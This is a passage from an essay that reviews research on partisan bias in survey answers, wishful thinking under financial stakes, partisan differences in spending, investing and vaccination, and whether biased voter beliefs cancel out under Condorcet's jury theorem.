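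Prior and colleagues found that people answered more accurately when paid for correct answers. In 2004 and 2008 they asked nationally representative samples about matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, and paid some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favour of a person's own party minus the percentage that were wrong against it. Bias was 11.5 percentage points (39.6 minus 28.1) without payment and 6.1 points with it, while correct answers rose from 32% to 37%.

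In 2008, another group got no money but read a short message saying it was important to answer accurately. Among people whose questions didn't mention the president, bias was 9.9 points in the ordinary survey, 3.8 points with payment and 3.4 points with the message. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions as a chance to give an opinion unless someone prompts them not to.

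The message's success is hard for a simple version of Caplan's theory to explain, because a polite request doesn't raise the penalty for mistakes. It suggests that some people weren't weighing the pleasure of a partisan answer against the penalty for being wrong. They may not have noticed that the question had a right answer that anyone cared about until the message reminded them, and voters get no such reminder at the polling station.

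Mentioning George W. Bush, then president, roughly halved the effect of both the money and the message. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, accuracy rewards work worst on the kind of question that politicians argue about, a limit Malka and Adelman stress. Most of the questions in these early studies divided the parties only slightly, and on more contentious subjects rewards sometimes do nothing. *Telling the truth about believing the lies* (Berinsky 2017) tested several ways of discouraging expressive answers about whether Obama was a Muslim and whether the US government was involved in the September 11 attacks. None reduced the share of people who endorsed the rumours.

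But rewards can have large effects even on heated questions. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid people for correct answers about subjects such as climate change and illegal voting, on which the gaps between the parties were mostly 30 to 50 percentage points. Payment reduced these gaps by about a third. Malka and Adelman consider this effect modest because the early studies found larger proportional reductions. Yet a third of a 40-point gap is about 13 points, which is more than the entire gap that Prior and colleagues found.

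### Two decades of studies together

The early results were larger than usual. For his review of this research, Matthew Graham collected the original data from 44 American studies, covering about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He put every answer on the same scale, from most favourable to Democrats to most favourable to Republicans, then analysed each study in the same way and averaged the results. This was more reliable than comparing the studies' published figures, because researchers had scored partisan bias in different ways.

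On average, the parties' answers were 19% of the scale apart in ordinary survey conditions and 14% apart when researchers tried to discourage expressive answers, a fall of about a quarter. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third. Both figures could understate expressive responding, since a small payment won't sway everyone who enjoys cheering for a party.

Asking people to be accurate or honest reduced the gap by only about two points. So did letting them express their feelings separately, for example by asking what they think of a politician before asking about facts. This method relies on the idea that people sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. A diner who hated the food may say that the service was terrible, but may be fairer about the service if the waiter also asks about the food.

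Another method, the *list experiment*, had no detectable effect. Researchers give people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a particular person endorsed an embarrassing one. A second group gets the same list without that statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. If partisans were mainly lying to impress or annoy the pollster, this secrecy should have made their answers more honest. But people may also lie for the private pleasure of cheering for their side, which secrecy doesn't remove, so the result doesn't rule out lying.

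Democrats and Republicans also agreed more than you would expect from the usual headlines. Across the 242 questions in Graham's data, their average answers had a correlation of 0.81 even without special encouragement, so when Democrats thought a number was high, Republicans usually did too.

### Why the cause remains unclear

As in Robbett and Matthews' experiment, a smaller gap could mean that people answered more honestly or that they thought harder. Some may also have looked up the answer.

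Graham checked who responded most to rewards and requests. Strong partisans should have more to gain from cheering and a stronger tendency to make convenient guesses, but the gap shrank by 21% among them, compared with 27% among weak partisans and 17% among people who merely leaned towards a party. Educated people should be better at both kinds of expressive responding because they know which answers help their party, but rewards and requests had no more effect on them than on anyone else. Prior and colleagues had found a larger effect among people who knew more about politics, though political knowledge is not the same as education.

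So neither theory did well. Better evidence would come from experiments that affect only one of the two causes. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, for instance, told people about a payment only after they had read the question. By then a guesser has had a chance to settle on a convenient answer, but a cheerleader can still decide not to lie. This works only once per person, because people expect a payment from the next question onwards.

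In another experiment, Peterson and Iyengar let people choose which sources to consult before answering. Payment didn't change their choices, which suggests that it didn't make them look for evidence more fairly. This is only modest evidence that partisans lie when they aren't paid, because payment could still have made them read the same sources more carefully.

If people trade accuracy against partisan pleasure, larger payments should also reduce partisan answers more than small ones. Malka and Adelman say that they generally did in Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, but Graham finds the evidence unconvincing, both there and in the only other experiment that varied the amount. This is an important gap in the evidence for Caplan's theory, in which demand for bias falls as its price rises. The studies show that people give less partisan answers when they are paid for accuracy, but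 not that their answers become steadily less partisan as the payment increases.

### Betting on the future

Two recent studies paid people to forecast the economy around the time of Trump's return to office, because nobody can look up a statistic that doesn't exist yet. The studies got very different results.

One is the study by Graham mentioned earlier, which PsyPost describes. The other is a preliminary paper by Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, which used questions modelled on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's regular consumer survey.

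| | Graham | Rholes and Wabitsch |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April and May 2025 | September 2024 and March 2025 |
| People | Over 2,800 | About 1,000 each time, some of them twice |
| Forecast | Upcoming figures for growth, unemployment and inflation | Inflation over the next year |
| Reward | $2 for the correct number | Up to $10, depending on accuracy, a year later |
| Measure of the gap | Difference in average answers, in standard deviations | Distance between the parties' whole distributions of answers |
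| Gap without reward | 0.44 | 8.6 before the election, 18.2 after |
| Gap with reward | 0.38 | 2.2 before the election, 6.1 after |

The reward made no significant difference in Graham's study. In Rholes and Wabitsch's study, it cut the gap by 75% before the election and 66% after it, or about 70% overall.

Their measure, the *Wasserstein distance*, is the average number of percentage points by which one would have to move Democrats' forecasts to make them match Republicans'. A few extreme answers can make it very large. If one Democrat in ten predicts inflation of 100% instead of 5%, those people alone add 9.5 points to the distance. The next table uses Rholes and Wabitsch's forecasts from March 2025 to show how much the choice of measure matters.

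| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, no reward | 14.9% | −1.6% | 16.5 points |
| Average forecast, with reward | 6.3% | −0.6% | 6.9 points |
| Median forecast, no reward | 5.0% | 1.8% | 3.2 points |
| Median forecast, with reward | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |

Rewarding accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers by 58%, but the gap between their median answers by only 38%. Much of the fall in the average gap came from people who stopped giving extreme answers. The typical Democrat and the typical Republican were less than 16 points apart even without the reward, and they still disagreed when rewarded for accuracy.

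Those people may have been venting about the president, but some may have been careless. Independents have no party to cheer for, yet in September 2024 the reward lowered their average forecast from 8.4% to 3.4%, about the same drop as among Republicans. Rholes and Wabitsch suggest that independents may share Republicans' economic outlook, but carelessness about percentages would produce the same result.

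But carelessness can't explain everything. When Joe Biden was president, the reward had a large effect on Republicans' forecasts and little on Democrats'. After Trump took over, the pattern reversed. The task hadn't changed, so supporters of the losing party must have been answering differently because their opponents were in power. This is good evidence that politics inflates unpaid forecasts. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan gap to *cheap talk*, meaning answers that people don't believe, but their results fit congenial inference equally well. A Democrat who thinks "Trump will ruin the economy" and forecasts 20% inflation may mean it until a reward leads her to consider what inflation usually is.

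The form of the reward could also explain part of the difference between the studies. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for forecasts closer to the truth, so anyone with an absurd answer could gain by making it less absurd. Graham paid $2 only to people who got the number right. Someone with a one in five chance of being right could expect 40 cents, and a bit more thought might have added a few cents.

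Graham's participants did respond to the money. They took longer and were more likely to leave the survey page, presumably to look for information. But they remained about as partisan as before, and the reasons they wrote down for their forecasts hardly changed. Because they tried harder and still disagreed, this is the best evidence in either study that people meant what they said.

Graham could still have missed a moderate amount of expressive responding. Payment usually reduces the partisan gap by a third, which here would have been only 0.15 standard deviations. If about 2,500 people were evenly divided by party and by whether they could earn the reward, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be roughly 0.16. His design may have been more precise, since he surveyed the same people more than once.

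The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Rewards eliminated many extreme forecasts of inflation, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans continued to disagree about the economy. Researchers could easily check this by asking the same people both sets of questions with the same kind of reward.

Rholes and Wabitsch also showed everyone the Federal Reserve's own projections and asked for a second forecast. Without rewards for accuracy, supporters of different parties appeared to learn different amounts from the projections, but rewards removed most of that difference. Experiments on motivated reasoning that don't reward accuracy may therefore overstate how differently partisans respond to the same evidence.

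### Which answer matters in an election?

Prior and colleagues called their findings "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". A voter who hides an awkward fact from a pollster still knows it and can use it when deciding how to vote.

Caplan thinks this is backwards. Nobody pays voters for being right, so an election is much more like the unpaid survey than the paid one. He believes partisans are intellectually lazy rather than dishonest, but adds that the distinction makes no difference to democracy, because weak incentives produce biased votes either way.

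He is right about the guesser, who will presumably guess just as lazily when she votes. The cheerleader is harder to predict. He knows that unemployment fell under a president he dislikes, and his ballot is secret, so he could take that into account when he votes. He could also vote the way he cheers, but that would make him an expressive voter in Brennan and Lomasky's sense, not a biased one.

Malka and Adelman give reasons to expect that a partisan who answers a survey question to show support for his party will vote the same way. Bullock and colleagues found that people's unpaid answers were strongly related to how they voted, and their paid answers much less so. Malka and Adelman infer that unpaid answers reveal the loyalties that guide political behaviour, while a reward temporarily hides them. They add that Robbett and Matthews' participants gave more partisan answers when they answered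 as voters.

Some researchers argue that partisans who give up one convenient belief replace it with another. Martin Bisgaard showed people economic news that reflected badly on their party. People often accepted the news but then decided that the government wasn't responsible for the economy. Khanna and Sood's participants sometimes admitted that a set of figures contradicted their views and then dismissed the figures as unreliable. If partisans can replace beliefs this easily, learning what someone really thinks about unemployment won't tell us much about their vote.

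Malka and Adelman see little reason to expect that Trump supporters who only pretend to believe he won the 2020 election will behave differently from those who really believe it. Even the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 may have been expressing themselves rather than acting on a sincere belief.

Graham replies that acting as if a claim is true doesn't make someone a believer. An answer can predict behaviour very well without measuring belief. For example, the simplest way to predict people's votes is to ask which party they support, but their answer isn't an estimate of unemployment. Graham seems clearly right about this. If party loyalty causes both a person's answer about the economy and their vote, the two will be correlated even if their beliefs about the economy affect neither.

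But Graham doesn't conclude that the paid answer is always better. If people make convenient guesses both when they answer unpaid questions and when they judge governments, the unpaid answer may be closer to the judgement they bring to an election. The paid answer is closer if they are lying when they answer unpaid questions. The choice depends on the cause of expressive responding, which most of the studies can't identify.

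Malka and Adelman's argument challenges Caplan as well as Prior and colleagues. Caplan's argument requires biased beliefs to change how people vote, but Malka and Adelman suspect that factual beliefs often have little independent influence on political behaviour, and that people adopt them to justify existing loyalties. If so, a partisan could have very biased beliefs about tariffs and still vote as he would with accurate ones, like the strong opponents of regulation in Le Yaouanq's town.

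## Do people drop convenient beliefs when mistakes cost them personally?

A voter who thinks the other party will ruin the economy risks almost nothing by voting on that belief, but he risks a good deal by moving his savings because of it. On Caplan's theory, he should be more careful with his savings than with his vote. If partisans keep acting on convenient beliefs even when they bear the whole loss themselves, the low personal risk of voting can't be the main reason they keep those beliefs.

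Paying people for correct survey answers is a poor test of whether they drop convenient beliefs, because some may never have believed what they said. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking about nonpolitical topics, so that nobody answers just to support their side. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at what partisans do with their own money and health.

### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. Some students played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and the others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Predictions didn't affect the price, so farmers had no financial reason to predict a high one.

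Farmers still predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, with a margin of error of about £240. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000. Including the 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions reduces the difference to £390.

The largest possible bonus was £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. Instead, the difference between farmers and bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The increase could easily be due to chance, but Mayraz could rule out a fall to a fifth. Mayraz could have missed a much smaller fall, of perhaps a quarter.

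The bias was £628 among the more confident half of students and £276 among the rest. This suggests that the bias didn't come from students who thought prices were unpredictable and just wrote down the number they hoped for, because then the least confident students should have been the most biased.

We can't learn much from a £5 bonus about what people do when their savings are at risk. The basic finding is also in doubt, because when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez repeated the experiment in 2022, they found that people leaned towards pessimism.

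### Shocks and losses

People may deceive themselves more readily about something they dread than about something they hope for. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this with electric shocks in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Each participant chose a shock strength they rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. They then saw a striped patch for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether its stripes leaned left or right.

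If the patch leaned in the threatening direction, the participant had a one in three chance of a shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered. Participants could earn money for correct answers, so they did best by reporting what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the threatening ones.

Three further experiments used a loss of money instead of the shock. The bias in the table is how much more accurate people were when the correct answer was the safe one, adjusted for task difficulty.

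| Task | People | Threat | Rewards for accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| One tilted patch | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| Eight tilted patches | 426 | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| Red and blue dots | 407 | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |

The larger reward didn't significantly reduce the overall bias in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with the small reward and 17.0 with the large one. People had noticed the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when more was at stake. In the first three experiments, this extra effort didn't make them more accurate.

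Engelmann and colleagues had started from a model in which people weigh comfort against money. It predicts a bias of

2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock or loss is, *q* is the chance that it follows a threatening pattern, σ is how much the person dreads it, *M* is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception. A large λ could hide the effect of the reward. If 2λ is 1, raising *M* from 1 to 20 cuts the bias by 90%, but if 2λ is 200, the same increase cuts it by only 9%.

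However, no value of λ can explain why the size of the threat made so little difference. In the formula, the bias is proportional to Z, so doubling Z should double the bias. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 added only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. (Reported anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, so the larger loss didn't feel fifty times as bad.) Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh small changes in what they gain or lose from self-deception. They suggest that self-deception is effortless up to a limit that depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, and impossible beyond it. This fits their finding that the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

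### Counting the dots

Unlike the other experiments, the fourth let anyone who wanted the right answer find it by counting. Participants saw 100 dots and had up to 40 seconds to say whether more were red or blue. The large reward raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

The large reward also reduced the bias among the 38% of people who said they sometimes counted. The 53% who never counted were equally biased with either reward. The 9% who always counted gave the right answer 88% of the time and showed little bias with either reward. This is weaker evidence than the main results because people chose for themselves whether to count, and only 36 always did. Still, money could plausibly reduce bias by leading some people to look more closely, which leaves them less room for wishful thinking.

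Earlier research on rewards is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite one study in which rewards reduced convenient memory errors, and another in which offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not reduce their optimism about their own team's upcoming games, whose results they couldn't yet check.

If this is right, Caplan's demand curve needs changing, because higher stakes helped only when people could use the extra effort to get clearer evidence. Someone thinking of buying a house near the factory can pay for an air test, and if it shows pollution, she will find it hard to keep believing the air is clean. She can't buy a similar test to find out whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, however much she stands to lose.

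In the fifth experiment, 600 people had the same possible earnings, but the money was described to half of them as losses from £16 and to the other half as gains from nothing. The loss group showed a bias of about 14 points towards the comforting answer. The gain group leaned about 5 points the other way, perhaps because they were hedging, since answering that they had not seen the lucky pattern might win them the accuracy bonus if there was no gain. Fear therefore seems to drive self-deception more reliably than hope does. This fits Le Yaouanq's model, in which citizens dread a dangerous factory, better than Alasalmi's, in which poor voters look forward to being rich.

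### Spending after an election

When the presidency changes hands, the winning party's supporters become more optimistic about the economy and the losing party's supporters become more pessimistic. If they believe what they say, the winners should spend more and the losers should spend less.

*Partisanship and Economic Behavior* (Gerber and Huber, 2009) used quarterly records of taxable sales and found that spending after presidential elections changed differently in counties with different politics. In a separate survey of 2,000 people who voted in the 2006 congressional elections, Democrats raised their planned spending on holidays by $286, from about $1,400, after their party won, while Republicans lowered theirs, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pocketbook politics*. But telling an interviewer about holiday plans costs nothing, so only the sales records are evidence of behaviour.

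McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed those records and found that the result disappeared when she left out one state in one year, Texas in 1996. She then collected data on the next two presidential elections and found no effect there either.

*Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) also found large partisan swings in expectations without matching changes in spending. The data included car registrations and credit-card spending by county, according to Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending*. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, people in areas that had opposed him said they planned to buy less, but they went on buying as before. After Trump's victory in 2016, the areas that supported him showed little sign of extra spending.

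Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, disagree. They found that in the weeks around the 2016 election, spending rose in postal districts that had voted Republican relative to those that had voted Democratic. After Joe Biden won in 2020, Republican households' spending fell relative to Democratic households', but less clearly. This later result is hard to interpret because the two parties' supporters had already been spending differently since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

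The two findings about 2016 may be compatible. Kamdar and Ray measured mostly small purchases, which people can change at once, whereas a household takes longer to decide on a car. A short burst of spending by voters whose candidate won could show up in weekly data but not in annual sales. These voters might also spend more because they are in a good mood, without expecting to earn more, or because they correctly expect the new president's policies to help their area.

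### The nation's jobs and one's own

Big swings in opinion about the national economy may have so little effect on spending because people's expectations for themselves hardly change. The most recent study, *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Koh, Monninger and Wang, 2026), compared what Americans expected for the country with what they expected for themselves across 12 presidential elections from 1980 to 2024. After Trump's victories in 2016 and 2024, Republicans' estimates of the chance that national unemployment would rise fell by 7.4 and 11.2 percentage points. Democrats' estimates fell by 7.7 points after Biden's victory. But people's estimates of their own chance of losing their jobs hardly changed with the presidency, and Republicans and Democrats did not diverge in their everyday spending or large purchases around the 2016 and 2020 elections.

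Koh and colleagues then simulated households' spending. When the simulation used people's fears about national unemployment as their own risk of losing a job, spending changed far more than it did in real households. The simulated spending was much like that of real households when it was based instead on people's stated fears about their own jobs.

Caplan's theory predicts this pattern. A false belief about the national unemployment rate does a household almost no harm, while a false belief about its own income could leave it unable to pay the rent. But people also know far more about their own jobs. A nurse can see whether her hospital is hiring, but she has to get the national figure from the news. The same contrast would appear if Democrats and Republicans merely trusted different news and nobody's wishes affected their beliefs.

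Partisans may have been sincere about the national economy even though their spending held steady. A nurse who expects a national recession but feels sure of her own job has no strong reason to cancel her holiday. Some pessimistic beliefs even give people a reason to spend sooner. After the 2024 election, Democrats were briefly more likely than Republicans to say it was a good time to buy durable goods or a car, possibly because they expected prices to rise.

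Kamdar and Ray's findings are harder to reconcile with this account. A single underlying mood explains people's expectations for both the country and their own finances, and it tends to reverse when the presidency changes party. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers identified people's politics. Koh and colleagues mostly had to infer it from characteristics such as age, education and region. In one of their two surveys, they could check these inferences, and only about 57% were correct. Such errors shrink every measured difference between the parties, so they could have hidden a modest shift in personal expectations. But they would also have shrunk the shift in national expectations, which was still clear. It therefore seems safe to say that politics affects what people expect for the country more than what they expect for themselves, but less safe to say that it has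 no effect on personal expectations.

### Savings

Investors are a better test, because their returns do depend on the national economy. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022), Maarten Meeuwis and colleagues used financial records from millions of American households. After the 2016 election, likely Republicans moved money into shares, and likely Democrats moved it into safer assets.

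If shares earn five percentage points a year more than the alternative, someone with $100,000 who moves a fifth of it out of shares gives up $1,000 a year. If she instead cast a mistaken vote on a policy worth $1,000 to her, her expected loss would be about $0.00002, based on the earlier figures.

Meeuwis and colleagues inferred people's politics from where they lived, so differences between places could have produced the pattern. For example, someone in an oil town might buy shares because Trump's victory made her job safer. They used detailed controls to rule out local conditions and the need to offset risks to income as explanations, and concluded that investors interpreted the same news through different views of how the economy works. This is good evidence that some partisans believe what they say about the economy, but it doesn't prove that their wishes biased them, since an honest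 Democrat and an honest Republican can disagree about what a tax cut will do to company profits.

A small share of investors who made large changes produced most of the effect. Most people's inaction is weak evidence for Caplan at best. They might have become cautious once their own money was at risk, but many people rarely touch their retirement savings for any reason.

### Health insurance

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health law of 2010, set up exchanges on which Americans could buy private insurance, often with a subsidy. Amy Lerman, Meredith Sadin and Samuel Trachtman, in *Policy Uptake as Political Behavior* (2017), found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to enrol through these exchanges, even after allowing for other differences. The researchers then ran a large field experiment, in which emphasising the market's role and playing down the government's closed the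 gap between the parties.

Local conditions and differences in health can't easily explain that result, because the wording changed neither. But the experiment doesn't show whether Republicans were wrong about the insurance. Some may have assumed a government scheme would be bad value, an assumption the new wording corrected or concealed. Others may have known it was good value and refused on principle, like the strong opponents of regulation in the factory town. Only the first group would have been mistaken about the facts. Either way, people seem to have let politics affect a decision that could leave them with enormous medical bills, although those who stay healthy will never receive one.

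### Vaccines

Before COVID-19 vaccines were available, people could believe they were dangerous at no risk to themselves. Every American adult became eligible in the spring of 2021, and anyone who then refused vaccination because of that belief risked dying of the disease. Caplan's demand curve implies that many people should then have abandoned the belief.

Many Republicans probably did reconsider, since most got vaccinated. But in surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, in autumn 2021, only about six in ten Republicans said they had received at least one dose, compared with nine in ten Democrats.

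Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) matched 538,159 people who had died in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter registration records. They then estimated how far deaths among each party's voters exceeded the number expected from earlier years, given people's age and county. Before all adults could get vaccinated, Republicans' excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than Democrats', a difference that could be due to chance. Once they could, it was 7.7 points higher.

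Registered Republicans became more likely to die than registered Democrats only after vaccines arrived. The two groups already differed in age, health and where they lived, so those differences are less likely to explain the gap. It was also widest in counties where fewer people were vaccinated. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated, and Republicans may have worn masks less or met more people indoors. Most of the gap came from Ohio, so it may not have been the same everywhere. Differences in vaccination are a likely reason for the gap, but the study doesn't measure how many deaths came from refusing a vaccine or what those people believed.

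Loyalty could also have kept people from getting vaccinated. Someone whose friends all refused might have privately thought the vaccine safe but skipped it to avoid an argument. That seems a large risk to take for such a small benefit, especially since she could have been vaccinated without telling anyone. Sincere distrust therefore probably explains more of the refusals. It is much less clear whether people distrusted the vaccine because they wanted to or because their sources misled them.

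Caplan could reply that people formed these beliefs as partisans, when being wrong had no personal consequences, and then relied on them in a decision where a mistake could harm them. That may be true, but a deadly disease is exactly the kind of subject he expects people to think harder about.

People may keep convenient beliefs that endanger them because they use those same beliefs to judge the danger. Suppose that refusing a vaccine adds 1 in 1,000 to a woman's chance of dying, and that she would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance. Refusing then costs her the equivalent of $10,000. But if she thinks the vaccine is more dangerous, she believes she is being careful. Experience will probably not correct her, because 999 times in 1,000 the refusal doesn't affect whether she lives.

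### Large losses and poor feedback

The table puts these decisions in rough order of how much a mistake could cost.

| Decision | Possible loss from a mistake | Chance to discover the mistake | Difference by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Debt or missed purchases | Good, within months | Little or none in most studies |
| Retirement savings | Thousands of dollars | Poor, since luck hides errors | Clear, but mostly from a few investors |
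| Health insurance | Ruinous medical bills | Poor, unless the person falls ill | Clear, but removed by different wording |
| Vaccination | Death | Very poor | Large |

Party seems to have mattered most for vaccines, though it should have mattered least there if the size of the loss were enough to make people correct their beliefs. These four decisions differ in too many ways to establish a rule. For example, politicians argued far more about vaccines than about household budgets. Still, together with the dot-counting experiment, the decisions suggest that people correct a convenient belief when they can easily see that it is wrong, and that a large personal loss helps mainly by prompting them to check.

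Caplan's comparison between voters and consumers therefore still partly holds, but for a reason he gives less weight. Shoppers often find out quickly that they have made a mistake, while a voter who wrongly supports a tariff may never find out, because she can't see what prices would have been without it. If her ballot decided the election, she would have much more to lose, but she still couldn't see those prices.

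## Do biased beliefs cancel out when votes are counted?

A voter who never learns that tariffs harm her may support them all her life. Her mistake still does no damage if another voter's opposite mistake offsets it. Whether biased beliefs lead to bad policy therefore depends on how far they offset each other across voters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. Suppose their errors are also *independent*, so that one person being wrong makes another no more or less likely to be wrong. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

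Say the town's factory is harmful, and each citizen has a 51% chance of correctly voting to regulate it. With 101 voters, the majority is right 58% of the time. With 10,001 voters, the average number of correct votes is about 5,100, which is 100 more than a majority needs. The count typically varies by only about 50 votes by chance, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that all citizens want to believe the factory is harmless, and that this lowers each one's chance of voting correctly to 49%. The majority is then right only about 2% of the time, even though the bias changes only two votes in a hundred. With more voters, the majority would be right even less often.

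The theorem can work even if most voters know nothing. If 2% of the 10,001 know the answer and everyone else tosses a coin, the majority is again right about 98% of the time, because the guesses nearly cancel and the informed voters usually decide the result. Romaniega Sancho (2021) calls this the "miracle of aggregation" in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. Caplan replies that uninformed voters don't guess at random.

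Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, voters still share evidence, concepts and circumstances that can mislead them together. Suppose the published evidence is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right when it is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading, which averages to 54%. If their errors were independent, a majority of 10,001 such voters would practically never be wrong. Because they share the same evidence, the majority is wrong about 20% of the time, and adding millions more voters wouldn't help.

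The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible, but accepts that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones. A wish that most voters share pushes their beliefs in the same direction, as misleading evidence does, so their errors don't cancel out.

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if we know nothing about voters' competence. He draws each voter's chance of being right separately from a range centred on 50%. High and low draws then average out, and the majority almost surely never becomes reliable, however many people vote. If the centre is below 50%, a large majority is reliably wrong. This is a good reason to ask for evidence of competence before invoking the theorem. But the result depends on drawing each voter's competence separately, whereas real voters face the same question and read much the same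 news. If they all had the same unknown chance of being right, and that chance was equally likely to be above or below 50%, the theorem's conclusion would have an even chance of holding.

### Biases in opposite directions

Voters often want different things to be true, so their errors can cancel. Suppose half the town wants the factory to be harmful and half wants it to be harmless. If it is harmful, each voter in the first group has a 71% chance of voting correctly, and each voter in the second has a 31% chance. The average is 51%, and the majority is right just over 98% of the time, as it was when every voter had a 51% chance.

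But if the second group makes up 55% of the town, the average falls to 49%, and the majority is right less than 2% of the time. The same town is almost always right when a factory is harmless, because the larger group's bias then happens to favour the correct answer.

The experiments that found liberals and conservatives about equally biased are therefore only partly reassuring. The two biases offset each other on an issue that divides the parties if the two sides are also about equal in number, but not on an error that both sides make. Caplan's usual example is protectionism, which he thinks appeals to the general public, and economists are far too few to outvote everyone else.

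### Voters who believe their own evidence

Some biases do almost no harm to a large electorate, whichever side has more supporters. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, study voters who each receive a private piece of evidence and would like it to be right. A voter's belief is a compromise between what she would like to believe and what the evidence supports:

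belief = w × desired belief + (1 − w) × Bayesian belief

Here *w* is the strength of the wish, from 0 for an unbiased person to 1 for someone who believes whatever she likes. Suppose a citizen starts at 50% and sees an alarming study that should take her to 80%. She wants the study to be right, so her desired belief is 100%. If *w* is 0.25, she ends up at 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80%, or 85%. A neighbour with the same *w* who sees an equally reliable reassuring study, and wants it to be right, ends up at 15% instead of 20%. Both are overconfident, but each votes as an unbiased person with the same evidence would.

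The bias therefore changes no votes if alarming and reassuring evidence are equally reliable. The case where their reliability differs is more complicated. Suppose 80% of citizens get alarming evidence if the factory is harmful, and 60% get reassuring evidence if it is harmless.

Acharya and colleagues assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide the result, which happens only when the other votes are evenly split. Each voter considers what such a split would imply about the factory. If everyone voted according to their own evidence, an even split would suggest that the factory was harmless, because a harmful one would have alarmed most of the town. Some citizens with alarming evidence therefore vote against regulation. Biased citizens do this less often because they have more faith in their own evidence.

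The table applies the model's formulas to a town with 21 voters.

| | Unbiased (w = 0) | Biased (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed citizens who vote for regulation | 87% | 91% |
| Chance the town is right if the factory is harmful | 97% | 99% |
| Chance the town is right if the factory is harmless | 93% | 90% |

The bias helps when the factory is harmful and hurts when it is harmless, but both effects nearly disappear in a town of many thousands. About 83% of alarmed citizens vote for regulation whether or not they are biased, and the correct option gets about two-thirds of the vote in either case.

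The bias fades because *w* stays the same as the electorate grows, while voters can infer more from an even split. A tiny change in the way alarmed citizens vote is enough to offset the bias. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the bias pushes these citizens towards evidence that is usually correct. If they ignored whether their vote was pivotal and just followed their own evidence, 80% or 60% of them would vote correctly, and a large town would still get the answer right.

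A little stubbornness can even help people learn from one another. In a second model by Acharya and colleagues, people choose between two restaurants one after another, and each sees where the earlier ones went. If each person's private tip is right 60% of the time, unbiased people ignore their own tips once one restaurant is two customers ahead, and the crowd ends up at the better restaurant 69% of the time. With a *w* of 0.4, people follow their own tips until one restaurant is five ahead, and the crowd gets it right 88% of the time. Early customers make more mistakes, but their choices reveal more to later ones. At a *w* of 0.5 or more, nobody follows the crowd, and only 60% choose the better restaurant. Something similar might happen when people announce their political opinions one by one before an election.

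### Wishing for a policy

The voter in Caplan's theory instead wants the factory to be harmless, whatever evidence she sees, because that would support the policy she prefers.

Under the same rule, suppose *w* is 0.5 and she sees the alarming study. Her desired belief in harm is now 0%, so she ends up at 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 80%, or 40%. A reassuring study would have left her at 10%. Even if she has no taste for or against regulation itself, she votes against it in both cases. In a town full of people like her, the vote would go against regulation whether or not the factory was harmful, so adding voters would not improve the decision.

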